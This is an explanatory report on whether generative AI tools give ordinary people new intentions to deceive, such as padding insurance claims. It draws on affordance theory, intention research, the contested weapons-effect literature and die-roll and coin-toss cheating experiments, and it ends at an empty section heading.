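# Whether access to AI tools gives ordinary people new intentions to deceive

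## What it means for a tool to create an intention to deceive

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or computer code on request. People mostly use them for ordinary work, but the systems also make several old forms of deception easy. Someone filing an insurance claim can add a dent to a photograph of a car door by typing a description of it. A student can hand in an essay that the system wrote. AI agents, which carry out whole tasks for a user, can fill in a form or send a report, whether true or false, while the user does something else.

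Deception here means an attempt to make someone believe what the deceiver takes to be false. AI tools almost certainly help people who already intend to deceive. It is harder to tell whether they also lead people to deceive who otherwise would not. If the tools only help people who were going to lie anyway, better detection of forgeries would deal with much of the harm. But if access gives ordinary people intentions they would not otherwise have had, more people will try to deceive, and the tool's design, including the wording of its suggestions, becomes part of the cause.

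### What a tool makes possible and what people notice

An affordance is an action that an object or tool makes possible for a particular user. The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the term, and *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, defines the affordances of an environment as what it "provides or furnishes, either for good or ill". A knife, for example, affords cutting and, handled differently, being cut. Affordances also depend on the user, so a ledge that affords sitting to an adult may be too high for a child. Photo-editing software has long afforded forgery to people trained to use it, while an image generator affords forgery to anyone who can type a sentence.

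Gibson developed the idea of affordances partly in opposition to Kurt Koffka, a Gestalt psychologist. Koffka held that a postbox "invites" the mailing of a letter, but only while the observer has a letter to mail. For Gibson, the postbox affords letter-mailing to any letter-writer in a place with a postal service, whatever that person needs at the moment, and its attraction to someone holding a letter is separate and temporary. By the same reasoning, an image generator affords faking a receipt to millions of people who will never fake one, so the affordance alone cannot explain why some people do. In Koffka's account, the need comes before the attraction. If this holds for AI tools, they are a convenience for people who already have something to fake. It would be stranger for a tool to create the intention, as if someone wrote a letter because they had walked past a postbox.

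The word then spread among designers, with some confusion. Norman (1999) took the blame in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, because his popular book on everyday objects had used "affordance" when he meant perceived affordance, an action the user perceives as possible. People can perceive an action as possible when it isn't, as in Gibson's example of a man who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it. Norman pointed out that a real affordance can also exist with no visible sign of it, and that someone designing for a screen mainly controls what users perceive as possible. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cognitive scientists still disagree about how to define affordances and whether people perceive them directly or infer them. Either way, what is possible can differ from what a user notices.

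There is a wide gap between what a chatbot can do and what its users think it can do, because an empty text box allows thousands of actions and shows almost none of them. A person may use an assistant for a year without it occurring to them that it could produce a receipt for a meal they did not eat. Another may be wrongly convinced that a generated receipt will fool an accounts department. A button or a ready-made sentence draws the user's attention to something the assistant could already do.

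### Wishing, being ready, intending

Someone has smashed a woman's car window, and she is about to make an insurance claim for the repair. She may wish the payout were larger, and it may occur to her that she could say there was a laptop on the back seat. She does not yet intend to deceive anyone, because an intention is a settled decision to do something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that even a person's strongest desire is not an intention, since a desire need not involve any commitment to act. An intention controls what a person does, resists reconsideration and leads to further reasoning about how to carry it out. Once the woman has decided to invent the laptop, for example, she starts wondering where to get a receipt for it.

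Readiness is a standing tendency to deceive when doing so is easy enough. A person can have it for decades without meeting such an occasion or forming an intention to lie. Psychologists who study risky behaviour have a similar idea in the prototype-willingness model. As the Sentience Institute summarises it, the model adds a "social reaction pathway" to the reasoned path, in which people act on their intentions. On the social reaction pathway, people do things they were willing to do but had never planned.

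Feasibility also bears on what a person can intend. People can wish for the impossible, but whether they can intend it is disputed. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* reports wide agreement only that intending an act requires some belief about it. Donald Davidson took the strict view that nobody can intend what they believe to be impossible. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri's *Impossible Intentions* tested how people outside philosophy judge the question. In the first experiment, 540 American adults read short stories in which a character calls an act either possible or impossible and then says they will do it. In one story, a captured soldier says he will withstand torture. Readers tended to agree that the character intended the act in both versions, but less firmly when the character thought it impossible (an average of 5.25 on a seven-point scale, against 6.32). In a second experiment,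 about a physicist who says she will solve a proof, some readers had to choose between "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends". Of these, 92% credited her with a real intention when she believed the proof possible, compared with 46% when she believed it impossible.

These findings concern how people use the word and don't show how intentions form. They suggest that Davidson's rule is roughly right but too strict for ordinary usage. Someone who is sure they could never produce a convincing fake can wish for one, but on most accounts it is doubtful that they can intend to produce one. A tool that makes the fake feasible removes an obstacle to intending it as well as to producing it, which complicates the calculations later in this report.

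### Substitution, enablement and new intention

To classify a lie told with an AI tool, ask what this person would have decided without the tool.

Suppose a man sends his insurer an AI-generated receipt for a camera he never owned. If he would otherwise have altered an old receipt with scissors and a photocopier, this is substitution, because he would have deceived the insurer anyway. If he had already decided to claim for the camera but would have given up because he couldn't produce a receipt, this is enablement, because the tool let him carry out an existing intention to deceive. If he would have sent in an honest claim without the tool, then the tool created a new intention to deceive, one he would not have formed without it.

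The counterfactual has to concern the decision to deceive, leaving aside the choice of means. Bratman observed that plans are usually partial and that people fill them in as they go. A man who has decided to cheat his insurer somehow, and later decides to do it with an image generator, has formed a new intention to use the generator but not a new intention to deceive. If choosing the means were enough, almost any use of a new tool would count as a new intention, and the category would be uninteresting.

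A fair comparison removes only the AI tool, or only one feature of it, such as its unprompted suggestions. Without the image generator, the man could still use a photocopier or ordinary editing software, or tell a false story over the phone. A person who would have lied on a different claim three years later, even without the tool, still has a new intention to lie on this one.

A tool can create a new intention to deceive in two ways. The first is by giving someone an opportunity to do what he was already willing to do. A man may always have been willing to pad an insurance claim if it took thirty seconds and looked safe, and the tool now makes that possible. His character hasn't changed, and a different easy opportunity would have had the same result. The second way is by changing what he is willing to do. He may have seen an assistant treat padding as routine so often that he no longer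 thinks of it as lying, and would now pad a claim by hand. The insurer would see identical receipts in both cases. Taking the tool away would end the padding in the first case, but in the second the man would still be willing to pad claims.

### Counting the steps

A simple chain keeps these possibilities apart:

lies = people × share who think of it × share of those who decide to × share of those who carry it out

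Each share applies only to the people remaining after the previous step. "Lies" covers any deception somebody carries out, including forged pictures. The first two shares determine the number of intentions to deceive, and the last determines how many of those become lies. Whether people decide to lie depends partly on what they would gain and partly on how uncomfortable they would be seeing themselves, or being seen, as dishonest.

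Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people make an insurance claim and 20% of them think of exaggerating it. If 10% of those 200 decide to exaggerate, there are 20 intentions to deceive. Half of the 20 go through with it, so the insurer receives 10 lies. If forging a document then becomes easy and 90% of those who have decided go through with it, there are 18 lies but still 20 intentions. Suppose an assistant also suggests the idea to people, so that 60% think of exaggerating.

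| Invented case | Think of it | Decide to | Carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Forging becomes easy | 200 | 20 | 18 |
| Forging is easy and an assistant raises the idea | 600 | 60 | 54 |

The middle row contains no new intentions. If the ten original liars all switch to the new tool, they are cases of substitution, and the other eight are cases of enablement. In the last row, 40 people have an intention they would not have had without the tool, and 36 of them act on it.

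Because the steps multiply, it is not always possible to say how much of a rise each change caused. Easy forging alone takes the total from 10 to 18, and the assistant's prompting alone would take it from 10 to 30. Together they take it to 54, which is 16 more than the 38 that would result from adding the two separate rises to the original 10. A company that studied either change by itself would underestimate their combined effect.

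The last row also assumes that people who needed prompting decide to lie as often as people who thought of it themselves. That may well be false, since those who never think of cheating an insurer may be more honest on average. If only 2% of the 400 newly prompted people decided to exaggerate, there would be 8 new intentions instead of 40, and about 25 lies in all. Prompted people could also lie more often than the row assumes, if a suggestion from an assistant made exaggeration seem normal and therefore less wrong. Finding out which is true would require experiments on suggestion.

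### Ease works on the decision as well

In the middle row, forging gets easier but the number of intentions stays at 20. The best-known psychological theory of intention gives a reason to doubt that this can happen.

Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour traces an intention to three sources: the person's attitude to the act, the social pressure they perceive, and their perceived behavioural control, which is roughly how far they believe they could do it. Bosnjak, Ajzen and Schmidt (2020), in *The Theory of Planned Behavior*, give the general rule that greater perceived control should go with a stronger intention. People then carry out their intentions when the opportunity arises, provided they actually have enough control. This fits Norman's distinction, since a person's beliefs about what a tool can do affect the decision, while the tool's actual capabilities affect whether the plan succeeds.

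If that is right, when people carry out a larger share of their intentions to deceive, the share who form such intentions will tend to rise too. Suppose people learn that forging is easy, and the proportion who decide to exaggerate rises from 10% to 13% as a result. The middle row then has 26 intentions and about 23 lies. Six of those intentions are new, even though no assistant suggested them.

There is good experimental evidence that people form stronger intentions to do something, at least for health behaviour, when they become more confident that they can do it. *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions* (2016) pooled 204 tests in which researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment that succeeded in changing their attitudes, perceived norms or self-efficacy, which is their confidence that they could do the thing. Raising self-efficacy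 strengthened intentions by about half a standard deviation, so the average treated person had a firmer intention than roughly seven in ten untreated people. Behaviour changed nearly as much. Changing attitudes or perceived norms had effects of similar size on intention.

Greater confidence in being able to do something does not always strengthen the intention to do it. *Reducing patient delay in acute coronary syndrome* describes a trial in which patients became more confident about phoning an ambulance for heart symptoms, but this gain was not significantly associated with stronger intentions to phone. One explanation the researchers offer is that the patients were already confident enough. The same could be true of many everyday lies. Anyone can overstate the value of a stolen bicycle on a claim form, so an AI tool adds little to their confidence that they could do it. It adds far more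 when the lie needs a document or photograph that the person could not have made without it.

The evidence from this tradition is thinner for dishonesty itself. *Predicting cheating behavior* reports a survey of 205 Chinese business students, who answered questions twice, a month apart. Those who felt more able to cheat had stronger intentions to cheat and later reported more cheating. But the students reported how able they felt to cheat and whether they intended to in the same sitting, so the survey does not show whether feeling able leads to the intention. The intention could come first, since a student who has already decided to cheat has reason to work out how. In *Progress on theory of planned behavior research*, Hagger and Hamilton (2025) criticize most work on the theory for the same problem of inferring causes from correlations.

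The theory also contains a dispute about how control affects intention, which bears on who would form the new intentions. Ajzen originally expected control to work partly by letting other motives through: people who feel able to do something form intentions that match their attitudes and the expectations of others. On that version, easy forgery produces intentions in people who already view forgery favourably, but not in people who hate the idea. The tool would do little more than give an existing readiness its opportunity. If control instead strengthens intention directly, whatever the attitude, some reluctant people should form the intention too. *Control Interactions in the Theory of Planned Behavior* (La Barbera and Ajzen, 2020) found support for a version of the original idea in three studies of voting, household waste and energy use. Where people felt more in control, their own attitude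 counted for more in their intention and social norms for less. *Moderation Effects in the Theory of Planned Behavior*, a larger analysis of 39 studies and 13,121 people, tested the same interactions for health behaviour. Hagger and Hamilton report that it could not distinguish control's influence on the link between attitude and intention from zero. It did find firm support for the idea that people who felt in control were more likely to act on the intentions they had.

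The larger analysis deserves more weight statistically, but its subject is a poor match for deception because few people morally object to exercising or taking medication. Moral objections might keep the share of people who decide to deceive low, however easy forging becomes. Finding out how far ease alone creates intentions to deceive requires studies in which people could actually lie.

### What would count as evidence

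If an insurer sees lies rise from 10 to 18 per 1,000 claims, more people may have intended to lie, or more of those who intended to may have gone through with it. There may still be 20 people who intended to lie, with 90% going through with it instead of 50%. Or the number who intended to lie may have risen from 20 to 36, with half still going through with it, which would mean 16 new intentions. New intentions could also form without changing the total. If 40 people intended to lie but a better fraud department meant that only a quarter of those intentions led to lies, there would still be 10 lies. The insurer also counts only the lies it catches, so if it goes from catching 30% of them to catching 60%, its figures double even though its customers behave as before.

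Better evidence comes from studies that give every participant an equally easy way to lie and vary only whether an assistant suggests lying. Any difference between the groups must then come from how many people think of lying or decide to do it. The simplest design uses a task where lying takes no skill, such as reporting a private die roll for money. Anyone can type a six, so an AI tool can hardly make the lie easier. If people randomly assigned the tool lie more than people without it, the likeliest explanation is that the tool changed what they decided. Even then, the difference between groups gives only the net number of new intentions, not which individuals had them. If the tool led some people to lie and deterred others, the difference would understate its effect.

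To separate thinking of lying from deciding to lie, experimenters need another comparison, in which they first mention to all participants that they could lie. If the tool still raises the rate of lying, it does more than bring the idea to mind. Asking people beforehand whether they intend to lie, though seemingly more direct, would itself give them the idea, which is one of the effects under study.

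To find out whether the tool has changed people's readiness to lie, researchers have to take it away. They would have one group work with the tool for a while and another work without it, then give both groups a new chance to lie unaided. If the groups then lie equally often, any difference while the tool was in use came from the occasion it provided. If the people who had the tool still lie more, their readiness has changed, and removing the tool will not by itself undo that change.

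## Whether the sight of a tool prompts its use: the weapons effect

A tool might create an intention merely by being seen. Seeing an object can bring to mind an act that people associate with it, and someone who has thought of the act may go on to do it. Psychologists call this cueing, or priming, and have tested it with weapons since the 1960s. The question about guns is similar to the one about AI and lying. A gun makes killing easier for someone who already wants to kill. Berkowitz and LePage (1967), in *Weapons as Aggression-Eliciting Stimuli*, tested whether seeing a gun also makes an angry man more violent.

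### The shock experiment

Leonard Berkowitz and Anthony LePage tested 100 male undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin. Each man met a partner who posed as another student but worked for the researchers. The experimenter said the study was about physical reactions to stress. The participant had five minutes to write down ways to improve a pop singer's sales and image, while the partner wrote down ways a used-car dealer could sell more. They would then grade each other's work in electric shocks, from one shock for very good to ten for very bad.

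The partner graded first, from another room. The participant got either one shock or seven, a number fixed in advance regardless of the quality of his ideas. The men who got seven rated themselves significantly angrier on a questionnaire. Each participant then went to the room with the shock machine to grade his partner. Some found a 12-gauge shotgun and a .38-calibre revolver on the table near the shock key. The experimenter told them to disregard the guns, which he described to some as part of the partner's own research and to others as somebody else's. Other men found only the shock key. A last group, all of whom had received seven shocks, found badminton rackets and shuttlecocks, which were there to check whether any stray object would loosen people's restraint.

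The men gave these average numbers of shocks in return:

| On the table | Men who had received one shock | Men who had received seven |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's guns | 2.60 | 6.07 |
| Somebody else's guns | 2.20 | 5.67 |
| Only the shock key | 3.07 | 4.67 |
| Badminton rackets | no such group | 4.60 |

The angry men gave 1.6 more shocks than the calm ones when nothing else was on the table, and about 3.5 more when the partner's guns were there. Part of this increase came from the calm men, who gave slightly fewer shocks when the guns were present, though that difference could easily be chance.

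The angry men gave significantly more shocks beside either set of guns than beside the rackets, but only the partner's guns made a significant difference compared with the bare table. Berkowitz and LePage also timed the shocks and found no reliable difference among the angry groups. The shocks lasted about 2.8 seconds in total beside the partner's guns and 2.1 seconds at the bare table. Most groups had 15 men and the racket group had 10, so a couple of unusually vindictive students could noticeably shift a group's average.

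### From the object to the act

Berkowitz thought the process was close to automatic. In his account, strong anger narrows a person's attention, the sight of a weapon sets off an aggressive response, and the person acts before weighing the consequences. Later theories add steps between seeing the weapon and acting. *Effects of Situational Cues on Aggressive Behavior* (Engelhardt and Bartholow, 2013) reviews the most influential of these theories, the General Aggression Model. In this model, a man who sees a gun has aggressive thoughts more readily because his memory links guns with violence. Those thoughts make him quicker to take a low grade as an insult. He then decides what to do, and at that point he can still restrain himself.

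Deception might follow a similar sequence. Someone filling in an insurance form sees a chatbot icon on her screen, which reminds her that people use chatbots to fake things. She then sees the box marked "value of items" as a chance to exaggerate, and she types a higher number.

The step from object to thought has the most direct support. Anderson, Benjamin and Bartholow (1998), in *Does the Gun Pull the Trigger?*, had people read words aloud as fast as they could. Before each word, people briefly saw a prompt, which was the name of a weapon or an animal in one experiment and a picture of a weapon or a plant in the other. People read aggressive words faster than neutral ones after a weapon, but not after an animal or a plant. This shows that weapons and aggression are linked in memory. But someone can read a violent word a fraction of a second faster without thinking of hitting anybody, and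 thinking of a lie one could tell requires a thought at least that specific.

An experiment with alcohol words bears on the next step, how people interpret the situation. In a study described by Engelhardt and Bartholow, Pedersen and colleagues briefly showed people words related to alcohol or to other things, then gave them feedback on an essay. Some were told it was the worst the reader had ever seen, while others got an ambiguous remark. Participants then chose how long the reader should hold a hand in painfully cold water. Those who had seen alcohol words chose a longer time, but only if the feedback was ambiguous. A second experiment found the same pattern, and the effect faded over 15 minutes. If lying works similarly, a cue would matter most where the truth is a matter of judgement, such as the value of an old bicycle, and less for a clear lie, such as advertising a laptop that doesn't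 exist.

According to the situated inference model, another theory in the same review, a cue changes behaviour only when people mistake the thought it triggers for their own reaction to the situation. Someone who realises that a gun on the table prompted an aggressive thought should discount that thought. If so, an unobtrusive icon could cue a lie more effectively than a button labelled "increase my claim", because people would know that the button had suggested the idea. The button could still encourage lying in other ways, such as by making it seem acceptable.

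### Failed replications and suspicious participants

Several groups repeated the shock experiment in the 1970s. Buss, Booker and Buss found no weapons effect, and neither did Ellis, Weiner and Miller. Ann Frodi did find one among 100 male high-school students in Sweden, but as Kennedy (2024) recounts in *Weapons effect*, the boys who saw weapons were more aggressive whether or not they were angry. Her result supports the general idea that seeing weapons increases aggression, but contradicts the original finding that guns had no such effect on calm men.

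Critics also suspected that the students had worked out what the researchers wanted from hints, which psychologists call demand characteristics. A shotgun is an odd thing to find beside a shock machine, and a cooperative student might conclude that he was supposed to be aggressive. Berkowitz and LePage had anticipated this objection. None of their participants voiced suspicion about the guns, and seeing the guns did not lead calm men to give more shocks. The researchers had also dropped 39 other students from the analysis, 21 of them for suspecting the partner. Among the dropped students, angry men who saw guns gave an average of 5.83 shocks, compared with 4.50 for angry men who did not.

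The evidence from the calm men is the strongest part of this reply. The students' own denials are weaker evidence, because a participant who has guessed the purpose of a study may be too polite to say so. A 1971 replication by Page and Scheidt strengthened the objection. According to Kennedy, they found the effect only in participants who had some idea why the guns were in the experiment and were not anxious about taking part.

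In 1990 Carlson, Marcus-Newhall and Miller pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found that the average effect of weapons on aggression was close to zero. They argued that weapons made unsuspecting people more aggressive while people who felt watched restrained themselves, so the two effects cancelled out. This would reconcile the average with the theory, but it fits poorly with Page and Scheidt, who found the effect among the more knowing participants.

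The psychologist Joseph Hilgard rechecked the 1990 figures on his blog, Crystal Prison Zone. He confirmed the overall result, an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations with a margin of error from −0.21 to 0.32, but could not reproduce the split between suspicious and unsuspecting people. As far as he could tell, the 1990 team had counted participants as unsuspecting unless the original experimenters reported otherwise, which is a weak basis for explaining away a null result.

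Popular accounts often cite a field experiment from 1975 in which a pickup truck sat at a green light for 12 seconds while researchers noted whether the driver behind honked. Some drivers saw a rifle in the truck's rear window, with a bumper sticker reading either "Vengeance" or "Friend". In *the weapons priming effect* (2016), Hilgard reread the original paper. Among the first 92 drivers, the rifle with the "Vengeance" sticker increased honking only when a curtain hid the truck's driver. In a second study of 200 drivers, the same combination increased honking among men in newer cars, reduced it among men in older cars and had no effect on women. Researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will usually find an effect in some subgroup, so these results are poor evidence that rifles make motorists aggressive.

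### The large meta-analysis and its correction

The largest review, by Arlin Benjamin, Sven Kepes and Brad Bushman, covers 78 independent studies from 1967 to 2017, with 151 effect sizes and 7,668 participants. It reports separate results for aggressive thoughts, hostile appraisals (reading a person or situation as hostile), angry feelings and aggressive behaviour.

The first version appeared online in September 2017. Hilgard asked for the data and found a mistake in how the team had combined results from the same study. He called it an "extremely innocent and common error" in Retraction Watch's *After losing two video game-violence papers, co-author's weapons paper is flagged* (2017). When the team checked their work, they also found a coding error. The journal published an *Expression of Concern* (2017) on 15 November, warning that at least one main conclusion was affected.

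The corrected paper came out in 2018. Its simple averages still show weapons increasing aggressive thoughts, hostile appraisals and aggressive behaviour, though not angry feelings. Some of the averages did not hold up when the team adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than null ones. In *Prominent video game-violence researcher loses another paper to retraction* (2018), a Retraction Watch article whose headline refers to a different paper, Benjamin said that weapons still appeared to influence thoughts and appraisals, but that the team could "no longer conclusively" say so for behaviour. Pictures of weapons also had a larger average effect than real ones, which is strange if the sight of a weapon causes the effect, and Benjamin had no easy explanation for it.

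Benjamin, who had run one of the 1998 word-reading experiments, later grew more sceptical. In *Revisiting the weapons effect database* (2019), he looked only at studies that measured the aggressive behaviour of strongly provoked people, the conditions under which the original effect appeared. Berkowitz's associates, such as former students and co-authors, had reported larger effects than independent researchers, and there were more signs that null findings were missing from their results. Benjamin called the behavioural result of 1967 "something of an urban myth".

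His later paper, *The interaction of mere exposure to weapons and provocation* (2021), tested the original claim that weapons matter more when people are angry. He found 11 studies that could have tested this, but five did not report the necessary result and three found no significant interaction between weapons and provocation. He examined the remaining three with a p-curve, which checks whether significant p-values fall well below the usual cut-off, as they tend to when an effect is real, or bunch just under it. Three studies were too few to show whether the effect was real.

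Some researchers still defend the effect in full. *The Weapons Effect*, a book chapter listed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, concludes that the sight of a weapon can increase aggression in provoked and unprovoked people of both sexes and all ages, and that even toy weapons have this effect. The simple averages give that view some support, but publication bias would inflate those figures. It is safer to conclude that weapons bring aggressive ideas to mind and may affect how people see a situation, while their effect on behaviour is uncertain and probably small.

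Other research on cueing also gives reason for caution. In 1996 Bargh, Chen and Burrows reported that students walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), the two studies had just 30 people each and found effects of about 1.04 and 0.79 standard deviations. Within two years another team had found effects only about a quarter to a third as large, and not statistically significant. A failed replication in 2012 helped discredit the finding.

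### Police officers with TASERs

*The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"* (2019), by Barak Ariel and colleagues, describes a trial with the City of London Police that tested the effect of a visible weapon on real police work. For a year, the researchers randomly chose which shifts would include an officer openly carrying a TASER, a device that disables people with an electric shock. Officers with TASERs used force 48% more often than officers on shifts without them. They fired the devices only twice, so nearly all the additional force was of other kinds, such as handcuffing or restraining people. Unarmed officers working alongside them also used force 19% more often.

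Random assignment makes this much better evidence than the honking study, but it doesn't isolate the sight of the weapon, because a TASER also gives an officer an option that other officers lack. An officer who knows he can fall back on it may be readier to grab a suspect he would otherwise have talked to. Suspects who notice the TASER may also resist more, and officers then respond with force. The first explanation would involve perceived control rather than cueing. Similarly, a man might exaggerate more boldly on the phone to his insurer because he knows a chatbot could fake a receipt, even if he never opens the chatbot.

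Holding a weapon could also change what people perceive. Earlier experiments found that people holding a gun were biased towards reporting that others had guns too. *Wielding a gun increases judgments of others as holding guns* repeated the test and found no difference in that measure of bias. The researchers then examined the accuracy and speed of people's answers instead.

### A gun and a chatbot

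Even if the weapons effect were well established, it would be hard to apply to lying. The angry men in the 1967 experiment had just received seven electric shocks from the person they were about to grade. They had a grievance and an approved way to act on it. The guns seemed to increase aggression that was already there. The closest match among insurance customers would be someone whose honest claim the company has just turned down. Going by the original findings, a cue would have little effect on a customer with no grievance and no wish for extra money.

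Guns also have one use that comes to mind before any other, and the experiments suggest that the weapons effect depends on what that use is. Science Trends' *The "Weapons Effect"* summarises a study in which guns for shooting people primed aggressive thoughts but the target guns of Olympic athletes did not. *Interactive Effects of Life Experience and Situational Cues on Aggression* (Bartholow, Anderson and colleagues, 2005) compared people who hunted or shot for sport with people who did neither. The hunters had fewer aggressive thoughts, and behaved less aggressively, after seeing hunting guns than after seeing assault guns, presumably because hunting guns made them think of hunting. The others mostly reacted the same way to both kinds.

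A chatbot has many uses, and few people would think of forgery first. Someone who uses it for recipes will probably think of dinner when she sees the icon. Cueing is more plausible for a feature with one obvious purpose, such as a button that adds damage to photographs, or for people who have mostly heard about chatbots in connection with cheating. This may include pupils whose teachers warn them every week about AI-written essays, though the same warnings could also make cheating feel more wrong. Berkowitz and LePage similarly allowed that the sight of a gun might restrain people more than it provoked them if they had learned to see weapons as morally bad.

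How quickly a person can act also matters. Someone at a shock key can act on an impulse at once, but faking a receipt means describing it, checking the result and sending it, with time to reconsider at each step. If the effect of cues to dishonesty fades as quickly as the effect of the alcohol words did, those cues should have more influence on a number typed into a box than on a forged document.

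### Bankers tossing coins

The best-known test of whether a cue affects dishonesty used questions as the cue rather than an object. In *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014), Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal asked half of 128 employees of a large international bank about their work there, and the other half about everyday matters such as how much television they watched. All of them then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, with about $20 at stake on each toss.

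The television group reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, close to the 50% that honest reporting should give. The group that had been thinking about the bank reported 58.2%. Lying was equally easy for both groups, so thinking about their jobs probably gave some bankers a new intention to lie. People from other industries did not become less honest when they answered questions about their own jobs. The researchers blamed the culture of banking.

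Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment in *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty* (2019), with bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. Reminding them of their profession did not significantly increase dishonesty. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal replied that banks choose whether to take part, and that those with something to hide may refuse. That is a fair point, and banks in different countries may also have different norms. But the original finding still comes from only one bank. Both experiments also made people think about who they were and how their colleagues behaved, which gave them more to think about than an icon on a screen would.

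None of these experiments involved an AI tool. Researchers could test whether the sight of one alone prompts lying by showing some people an inactive chatbot icon and others an inactive neutral icon while everyone reports the results of private coin tosses for money.

The experiment would have to be very large. Suppose that 10% of people lie without the icon, and that the icon shifts the tendency to lie by 0.05 standard deviations, the average effect of weapons on aggression in the 1990 data. The share of liars would rise to about 10.9%. An insurer with a million claims would receive about 9,000 more dishonest ones, but an experiment would need roughly 18,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if the researchers could tell exactly who had lied.

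## How many people cheat when cheating is easy

The bankers' coin toss is one of several hundred experiments in which people can lie for money with no skill and almost no risk. These experiments measure people's readiness to deceive. A tool that made other lies equally easy would tempt few people if almost nobody lied under these conditions. If almost everybody did, then insurance claims would be honest mostly because lying on them is difficult.

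### Counting liars without catching any

The best-known test is the die-roll task. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and is paid accordingly. Researchers never learn what any one person rolled, but they can estimate how much the group lied by comparing its reports with what a fair die would produce over many rolls.

Suppose 600 people each roll a die once, and anyone who reports a six wins a prize. About 100 of them should roll a six. If 250 report one, then about 150 of the 500 who rolled something else must have lied, or 30%, though nobody can tell which of the 250 reports were false.

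This estimate assumes that every liar claims a six, which is reasonable when only a six pays. If a five pays nearly as well, some people who rolled a one will say five, perhaps because it looks less suspicious. They won't show up among the extra sixes, so the 30% estimate will be too low.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, introduced the task, and their results show how much the assumption matters. They added it to the end of other experiments with students in Zurich. A roll of 1 paid one Swiss franc (then about 80 US cents), a 2 paid two francs, and so on up to five, but a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room. They also encouraged everyone to roll several times to check that the die was fair, although only the first roll counted, so the number left showing on the desk proved nothing. The 389 students who were doing the task for the first time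 made these claims:

| Francs claimed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Expected share if all were honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Counting the extra five-franc claims in the same way suggests that 22% of the students lied. The claims of zero francs give a higher estimate. Nobody gains by falsely claiming nothing, so the students who claimed nothing were presumably telling the truth. They made up 6.4% of the group, but 16.7% should have rolled a 6, which paid nothing. So only about 39% of the students who rolled a 6 admitted it, and 61% lied. The two estimates differ mainly because many students lied without claiming the maximum, and a lot of them seem to have claimed four francs.

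The share of all students who actually lied is somewhere in between. The surplus of four- and five-franc claims means it is at least about 29%. It is at most about 51% if students who would admit to the worst roll would also be honest about a better one, since those who rolled a 5 could not gain by lying. Because only 25 students claimed nothing, the estimate that 39% were honest could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points in either direction by chance.

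People can also claim modest amounts for reasons other than honesty. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi let 34 other students choose a sum from zero to five francs without rolling a die, and five of them took less than the maximum, apparently because they didn't want to look greedy.

### Hundreds of experiments together

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pooled 565 experiments containing 44,050 choices and compared four kinds of task. Coin-flip tasks have two possible outcomes, and die-roll tasks have three or more. In matrix tasks, people search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10, then report how many grids they solved. In sender–receiver games, the sender tells the receiver which of two options will earn the receiver more, and usually profits if the receiver believes a false answer.

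| Task | Share of people who lied | Average false gain, as a share of the maximum possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sender–receiver game | 51% | 51% |
| Die roll | 52% at most | 30% |
| Matrix | 48% | 17% |
| Coin flip | 30% | 31% |

The last column shows how far people exaggerated. If each point on a die paid a dollar, honest reports would average $3.50 and the largest possible claim would be $6. An average claim of $4.24 is about 30% of the way from $3.50 to $6. The die-roll figure for liars is an upper limit because it comes only from people with the worst roll, who had the most to gain by lying.

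Roughly as many people lied about matrices as about dice, but they told smaller lies. One likely reason is that large lies about matrices are hard to believe. Anyone can roll the winning number, but in 91% of the matrix experiments no participant solved every matrix. If implausibility keeps lies small, a tool that produces a convincing receipt for an expensive item could increase the size of lies as well as their number.

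Fewer people lied about coin tosses than about die rolls. Someone who tossed the losing side can lie only by reporting the opposite, while someone who rolled a two can say three. Many people who would refuse to tell an outright lie may be willing to stretch the truth. If so, an AI assistant that offered to round up the value of a bicycle would tempt more people than one that offered to invent a bicycle the person never owned.

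However, the comparison between tasks is shaky. Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) argued in *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, that such averages mostly reflect which experiments researchers happened to run. Of the 163 coin-flip results, 48 came from a single project that offered people in 16 countries a Lindt chocolate for reporting the right colour. Only 18% of them lied, perhaps because the rest didn't want the chocolate enough. Counting that project once instead of 48 times would raise the coin-flip average from 30% to 35%. The bloggers also objected to results in which supposedly everybody had lied. In one, nobody in a group of 60 had reported the worst outcome, but only about four people would have been expected to get it by chance.

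Gerlach and colleagues accepted some of this criticism and corrected several errors. With stricter rules, they still got 50% for die rolls and 30% for coin flips. They agreed that only controlled experiments could explain the difference. Their original paper had already reported signs of publication bias in nearly all the measures.

Results also vary widely within one kind of task. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) reviews earlier experiments and reports that the share of people who were completely honest usually fell between 40% and almost 70%, though in one study hardly anybody cheated. Students account for 63% of the observations that Gerlach and colleagues pooled, and people lied more in laboratories than in field studies, so a figure of "about half" from this literature can't be assumed to hold for insurance customers. It is reasonable to conclude that at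 least a large minority of people will tell a small lie for money when the lie is private and carries no penalty.

*Preferences for Truth-Telling*, by Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019), combined 90 studies and found that people also gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The Zurich students gave up less, about three-fifths. They would have averaged 2.50 francs by reporting honestly and five by always claiming the highest payoff, and they averaged 3.52.

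### Who changes their mind when lying gets easier

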